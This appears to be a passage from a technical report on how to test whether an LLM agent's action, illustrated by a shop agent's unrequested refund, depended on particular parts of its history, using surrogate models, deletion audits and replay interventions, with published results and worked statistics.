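Surrogate A could be a model closely related to the agent's model. Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, the pair with the highest attribution fidelity on BoolQ, are an approximate example. Chlenski and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.956 between their outputs.

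Surrogate B issues the refund because the parcel is late and does not respond to the memory entry. Its action matches the agent's, so the shop would have no reason to doubt an explanation that attributed the refund to the courier's delay. A surrogate is especially likely to match the agent's action for different reasons when almost any model would take that action. Most models will look up an order after a customer gives its number, so agreement on that step reveals little about what else they respond to. Routine steps also inflate the overall agreement rate. If 18 of a run's 20 steps are routine, a surrogate that matches the agent only on those still reaches 90% agreement. The shop should therefore report agreement on refunds separately from agreement on lookups.

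Surrogate C has a bias against paying out money, which lowers its log-odds by 5 with or without either part. It would not have issued the refund, but both of its attributions are exactly right. A shop that rejected every surrogate whose action differed from the agent's would therefore reject this one despite its correct attributions. Surrogate D ignores the memory entry, perhaps because it was trained to act only on the customer's request. Here the mismatch is a useful warning, since the agent issued the refund because of that entry.

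When the shop replays the recorded history, the agent, A and B all issue the refund. When it replays the history without the memory entry, the agent and A send a status update instead, while B still issues the refund, so only this second replay distinguishes A from B. C and D both send a status update with or without the entry, so the shop can't tell them apart by their actions. It has to compare their log-odds to see that C responds to the entry.

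We don't know how often each combination occurs with LLM agents. No published study appears to report both how well a surrogate matches an agent's trajectories and its attribution error measured on the agent itself. Chlenski and colleagues come closest, but they compare single answers. Liu and colleagues use trajectories but judge the attributions against annotations. Qian and colleagues have attributions from the agent itself for eight runs, because the same Llama model acted and supplied the attributions. Computing the same scores on other models as surrogates would show which combination each action in those runs falls into, but eight runs are too few to estimate how common each combination is.

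## Finding the individual attributions that cannot be trusted

A surrogate that explains the agent well on average can still be wrong about a particular refund. Attribution fidelity summarises thousands of inputs, so it doesn't show which individual attributions are wrong. When the surrogate and the agent choose the same action, that is only weak evidence that the same parts of the input led to it. The analyst has to choose which attributions to test on the agent, since testing all of them would defeat the purpose of the surrogate. The analyst can check for several possible warning signs using only the surrogate's own scores.

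### One part that far outscores the rest

A ranking with one dominant part should tolerate more imitation error. Suppose that removing the memory entry lowers the surrogate's log-odds for the refund by 6, and removing any other part lowers them by at most 1. The ranking depends only on the log-odds for the histories with a part removed, so another part can rank above the memory entry for the agent only if the surrogate's imitation errors on the two corresponding histories differ by more than 5. If the two largest drops were 1.2 and 1.0, a difference of just over 0.2 would be enough to swap them.

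Chlenski and colleagues tested a version of this idea on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, their best open surrogate for GPT-4o. For each sentence i of the passage, they computed

sᵢ = Δℓᵢ · sign(ℓ)

where ℓ is the surrogate's log-odds and Δℓᵢ the sentence's attribution, as before. Multiplying by the sign of ℓ makes sᵢ positive if the sentence favours the answer that the surrogate gives. The highest sᵢ in a prompt is the surrogate's support, and computing it requires nothing from the target. They then compared the third of prompts with the highest support with all the others, and counted how often two models had the same most influential passage sentence.

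| Models compared | Same top sentence, high-support third | Same top sentence, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o | 82% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B and each of six hosted models | 76–86% | 43–53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and each of six hosted models | 70–84% | 42–48% |
| Pairs of hosted models, on Qwen's high-support third | 78% | 49% |

For GPT-4o, a random choice of sentence would match in 29% of the high-support prompts. Choosing the sentence that shares the most content words with the question would match in 63%, so much of the agreement can be achieved without any model. An analyst can compute the same baseline on a log. If word matching also ranks the memory entry first, the surrogate has added little evidence for that entry.

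The last row shows that the hosted models also agreed with one another more often on prompts with high support. This suggests that high support works partly because it identifies questions on which almost any model relies on the same sentence. The surrogate's ranking is a good guide on those questions, but it reveals little that is specific to the agent.

This result comes mostly from prompts that the surrogate answered "true", which made up 82–86% of the high-support prompts. When Qwen answered "false", its top sentence matched the target's in only 53–68% of high-support prompts, compared with 44–52% of the others. A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a false answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deletion can't attribute an answer to a missing sentence. The same problem would arise with an agent that issues a refund because no delivery confirmation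 has arrived.

High support also stops helping when the target makes a mistake that the surrogate doesn't share. When a target answered wrongly and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, their top sentences matched in 66–80% of the high-support prompts. When Qwen answered correctly instead, they matched in 40–49%, no better than on the other prompts. A mismatch in actions can be harmless, but here it coincided with much worse attributions. This is a problem for the shop, because a sensible surrogate would not issue an unrequested refund.

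The high-support third is also defined relative to a set of prompts, so it gives no fixed threshold. The shop could compute the largest drop in refund log-odds for each of a few hundred logged refunds and see where the disputed one ranks. Nobody has tested whether the percentages from BoolQ hold for such a ranking.

### A confident surrogate

The surrogate's confidence in its answer did not help identify which explanations to trust, since higher confidence did not raise the match rate in any of the twelve surrogate-target pairs. Chlenski and colleagues tested this by ranking the same prompts by the size of the surrogate's log-odds, |ℓ|. For Qwen, the top sentences matched in 57% of the most confident third and 61% of the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 55% and 58%.

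A model can be confident without relying on any single sentence. Suppose eight parts of a log each add 1 to the surrogate's log-odds for a refund, for a total of 8. In another log, the memory entry adds 6 and everything else together subtracts 4, for a total of 2. The surrogate is more confident in the first log, but a small imitation error there can change which part ranks first. For Qwen, confidence and support had a slightly negative rank correlation (−0.29).

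Ranking by the target's confidence helped a little. With Qwen as the surrogate, it gave median match rates of 66% and 58%, with an improvement for five of the six targets. But an analyst who has the target's log-odds can usually measure some of its attributions directly.

### Several surrogates that agree

An analyst can also run several surrogates and trust the attribution if they all pick the same part. Liu and colleagues use this rule in their three-model system for auditors' questions. A fourth model picks from the three models' top-three lists only when their first choices differ.

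The three models agreed on 394 of the 1,041 held-out questions, and their choice matched the label in 77% of those cases. On the remaining questions, the fourth model's choice was right 57% of the time. Agreement is therefore a useful sign, but all three models chose the same wrong step on 90 questions. Individually, the models were right on 38%, 57% and 54% of the questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over 20 wrong steps, we would expect less than one unanimous error in the whole test.

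The system did worst on questions about where a value came from, and its mistakes there show how such shared errors arise. In 87% of them, the fourth model could not have chosen the right step, because the three small models had agreed on a wrong one or none had ranked the right one in its top three. In 73% of the errors, the system picked a later mention of the value. In the earlier ZIP code example, it should have chosen the order record but chose another address change that reused the code.

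All three models use the same scoring method, so agreement between them can't reveal a flaw in it. The method measures sensitivity and relevance but can't represent which mention came first. When Liu and colleagues let the fourth model choose even after a unanimous vote, accuracy on these questions rose from 36.5% to 45.1%. Since the labels don't measure dependence, these figures don't measure how often a unanimous choice is the part that GPT-4.1 depended on.

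An analyst who trained the surrogate can retrain it with different random seeds and see whether the attributions change. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, used this idea for fast models that learn to predict another model's attributions. With k retrained copies and d parts, their warning score is proportional to

Σᵢ Var(A₁(i), …, A_k(i)) / d

where A₁(i) is the first copy's score for part i. Inputs with a high warning score get a new attribution that combines the fast model's prediction with fresh queries to the model under study.

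This would sometimes catch the earlier problem, where the memory entry and the delay always occur together. Copies with different seeds might divide the credit between the two differently, which would make the variance high. But if their shared pre-training leads every copy to credit the delay, the variance will be near zero even though the attribution is wrong.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also train a separate model to predict the size of the error from the text itself. Because it is trained on attributions computed on the model under study, it can learn errors that all the copies share. A shop that has tested many refunds on its agent could use the results in the same way to decide which to test next.

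### Removing the top-ranked parts from the agent's history

The direct check is to remove the parts that the surrogate ranks highest and see whether the agent still acts the same way. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) applies this test to several attribution methods and compares them with a random ranking. If the API returns no log-probabilities, the paper measures how much the meaning of the response has changed. For a refund decision, the shop only has to count how often the agent still issues the refund.

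The test needs the random comparison because an agent may react to any gap in its history. If removing the memory entry stops half the refunds, but removing an arbitrary tool result does too, the test has shown that the agent is sensitive to gaps, not that the memory entry caused the refunds. The randomly chosen parts should be about as long as the top-ranked ones and come from the same kinds of message.

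A part can also be enough to produce an action without being necessary for it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tests the two properties separately by running a model with the full context, with no context, without the top-ranked segments, and with only those segments. If the agent still issues the refund without the memory entry, but also issues it when the entry is the only evidence left, something else in the history can take the entry's place. *Cited but Unused* (2026) finds that removing a passage has little effect when other passages or the model's own knowledge supply the same value, whichever source the model used. A small effect from removing a part doesn't prove that the part played no role.

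### Replay with interventions

*Causal Agent Replay* extends the test from one action to the rest of the run by rerunning the agent from a chosen step. It offers five kinds of change at that step:

| Intervention | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The agent decides again after the same history |
| Force an action | The agent sends a status update |
| Replace a tool result | The courier reports that the parcel is on time |
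| Edit the history | The memory entry is absent |
| Change the model | A different model decides from this step on |

The first intervention changes only the random draw, so it shows whether the outcome could still have changed at that step. However, redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose the agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Redrawing from the lookup might cut the refund rate to 40% even though the lookup had no influence, because the agent also decides again. The method therefore places the cause at the latest step where redrawing still has an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. If redrawing from the decision gives 45% and redrawing from the refund call gives 100%, the cause is the decision. The analyst can then edit what the agent had read before that step to find out which input led to the decision.

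When a failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong, assessing each step separately counts the blame twice. *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values for these cases and checks them on an artificial run with a known answer. In that run, each of two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, and the run fails only if both do. The probability of failure is 1 if both recorded actions are kept, 0.3 if one is, and 0.09 if neither is. Keeping a step's recorded action adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if the other step is redrawn and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it is not, so each step's Shapley value is the average, 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and almost zero for a third step that had no effect.

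The method has passed its tests only on artificial models like this one, in which the cause was known in advance.

### How far replays agree with themselves

Testing the agent directly removes the fidelity gap but not sampling error. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) measured how large that error can be for Qwen2.5-7B acting in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each of 172 steps, Zhang had the agent continue 16 times after its recorded action and 16 times after each of four alternatives. The step's effect was the success rate after the recorded action minus the average rate after the alternatives. Zhang then repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

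The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.736 but a rank correlation of only 0.330. Both had been 0.236 when one set used 1 continuation per action instead of 16, so the extra continuations barely improved the rank correlation. The order was more stable within a single run, where 103 of the 150 untied pairs of steps had the same order both times. The confidence interval excluded zero for only 3 of the 172 steps, so 80 continuations per step were rarely enough to show that a step had mattered.

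Zhang also tested whether scores for the steps could help find a good place to intervene in 30 failed runs. Two of the scores were based on how probable the agent's actions were, and another came from a larger model acting as a judge. Zhang used each score to pick a step, then used earlier replays to pick the best alternative action there. For the two probability scores, the new action raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the agent's own action at the same step (interval 0.6 to 20.6). Compared with applying the same procedure to random steps, the gain was only 3.3 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3). The 8.5-point gain may therefore come mostly from trying several actions and keeping the best, rather than from using the scores to pick the step.

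The comparison with the agent's own action also matters, because a recorded outcome may not be typical. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) subtract the agent's success rate when it repeats its original action and then continues. They began with 78 failures on tasks that the agent had failed repeatedly, but dropped 16 as unstable because the agent succeeded in more than one in five continuations when restarted from its own run.

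Simulated tools can also introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and including it removed every difference. An analyst should therefore compare an unedited replay with the original run, not only with other replays.

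### An audit of one refund

Suppose the shop's API returns only text, the history has 40 steps, and the surrogate ranks the memory entry first, the tracking result second and a policy clause on refunds third. The shop can audit this ranking as follows:

1. Make eight versions of the history: the original, three that each lack one of the top-ranked parts, one that lacks all three, and three that each lack a randomly chosen part.
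2. Ask the agent for its next action 20 times after each version, without carrying the action out.
3. Mix the requests in random order, so that an update to the hosted model affects all versions alike.
4. Count the refunds.

The results below are invented.

| Version of the history | Refunds | Rate | Fall from original | Standard error of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | | |
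| Without memory entry | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Without tracking result | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Without policy clause | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Without all three | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Without one random part (three versions) | 54 of 60 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from 20 runs, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/20 + p₂(1 − p₂)/20]

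For the memory entry, this is √[(0.09 + 0.21)/20], or about 0.12. The fall of 0.60 is almost five times as large, and the random deletions caused no fall, so the refund depended on the entry. Other factors also influenced the refund, since the agent still issued it in 30% of runs without the entry.

The fall of 0.10 for the tracking result is smaller than its standard error. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.12 to a fall of 0.32, so the tracking result might have no effect or a considerable one. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with small counts, gives p = 0.0002 for the memory entry and 0.66 for the tracking result. The shop would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

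The version without all three parts helps detect redundancy, as with the earlier pair of memory entries. If only this version had lowered the refund rate, the shop could have reported that the refund depended on the three parts as a group. The original version shows whether the logged refund was typical. If it had produced only 2 refunds in 20 runs, the logged refund would have been unusual, and the rate would have been almost too low to measure a fall.

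The audit takes 8 × 20 = 160 calls. Full leave-one-out on the agent would take 41 × 20 = 820, so using the surrogate's ranking saves about four fifths of the calls. Running fewer tests also reduces false alarms: if no part mattered, 40 tests at the 5% level would produce two significant results on average, while three tests would produce 0.15.

If none of the top-ranked parts had made a difference, the shop would have learned that either the surrogate's explanation was wrong or the effects were too small to detect. It could then search without the surrogate by deleting eight blocks of five steps, using another 160 calls, and then testing each step in the most influential block, using 100 more. Including the audit, the total would be 420 calls, still only about half as many as full leave-one-out needs. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used a similar search in *AttriBoT* and found a correlation of 0.97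 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the sum of its sentences' separate effects. The search can miss a block whose steps have opposite effects.

This audit covers only the agent's final decision, so it can miss an entry whose content the agent had already repeated in its own messages. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) avoids this by deleting a document at the step where a search agent receives it and replaying the run from there. If the memory entry arrived at step 5, each replay of the shop's agent would need about 35 new calls, or about 700 for 20 runs. The shop would also have to simulate the tools. Replaying makes sense only when the audit of the final decision finds no effect or when the log shows that the agent repeated the entry's content.

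### When to report, qualify or withhold

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history should come with such a test, or with an estimator checked against such tests. A surrogate could serve as that estimator if the shop measured how often the surrogate's top-ranked part passed the audit on a random sample of refunds. If 40 of 50 audits passed, the shop could say that the top-ranked part is right for about 80% of similar refunds, give or take 11 percentage points.

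The table applies this to single attributions. "Recommendation" marks a rule that no study has validated for LLM agents.

| What the analyst has found | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the part changes the agent's action far more than removing random parts | Report dependence, with the counts, the model version and the dates | Direct measurement on the agent |
| Only removing several parts together has an effect | Report that the action depended on the group | Direct measurement on the agent |
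| The fall is within the noise | Report "no effect detected" and give the interval | Standard statistics |
| The agent rarely repeats the action on the original history | Withhold the cause of this action, or run many more repeats | Recommendation, in line with the stability check in *ReplayRCA* |
| One part dominates the surrogate's scores and the surrogate takes the same action, but nobody has tested the agent | Report a likely cause and name the surrogate | Recommendation, based on match rates of 70–86% on BoolQ |
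| The surrogate's top scores are close together | List the candidates without choosing one | Recommendation, based on match rates of 42–53% for low support on BoolQ |
| The surrogate would have acted differently | Withhold until a test on the agent | Recommendation, based on match rates of 40–49% for errors the surrogate did not share |
| Several surrogates agree | Treat their choice as the first part to test | Recommendation, since 23% of unanimous choices missed the label |
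| The surrogate is confident | Give this no weight | No improvement in any of twelve pairs on BoolQ |
| The agent's model is no longer available | Withhold claims about dependence, and report only what the log shows about origin or relevance | Recommendation |
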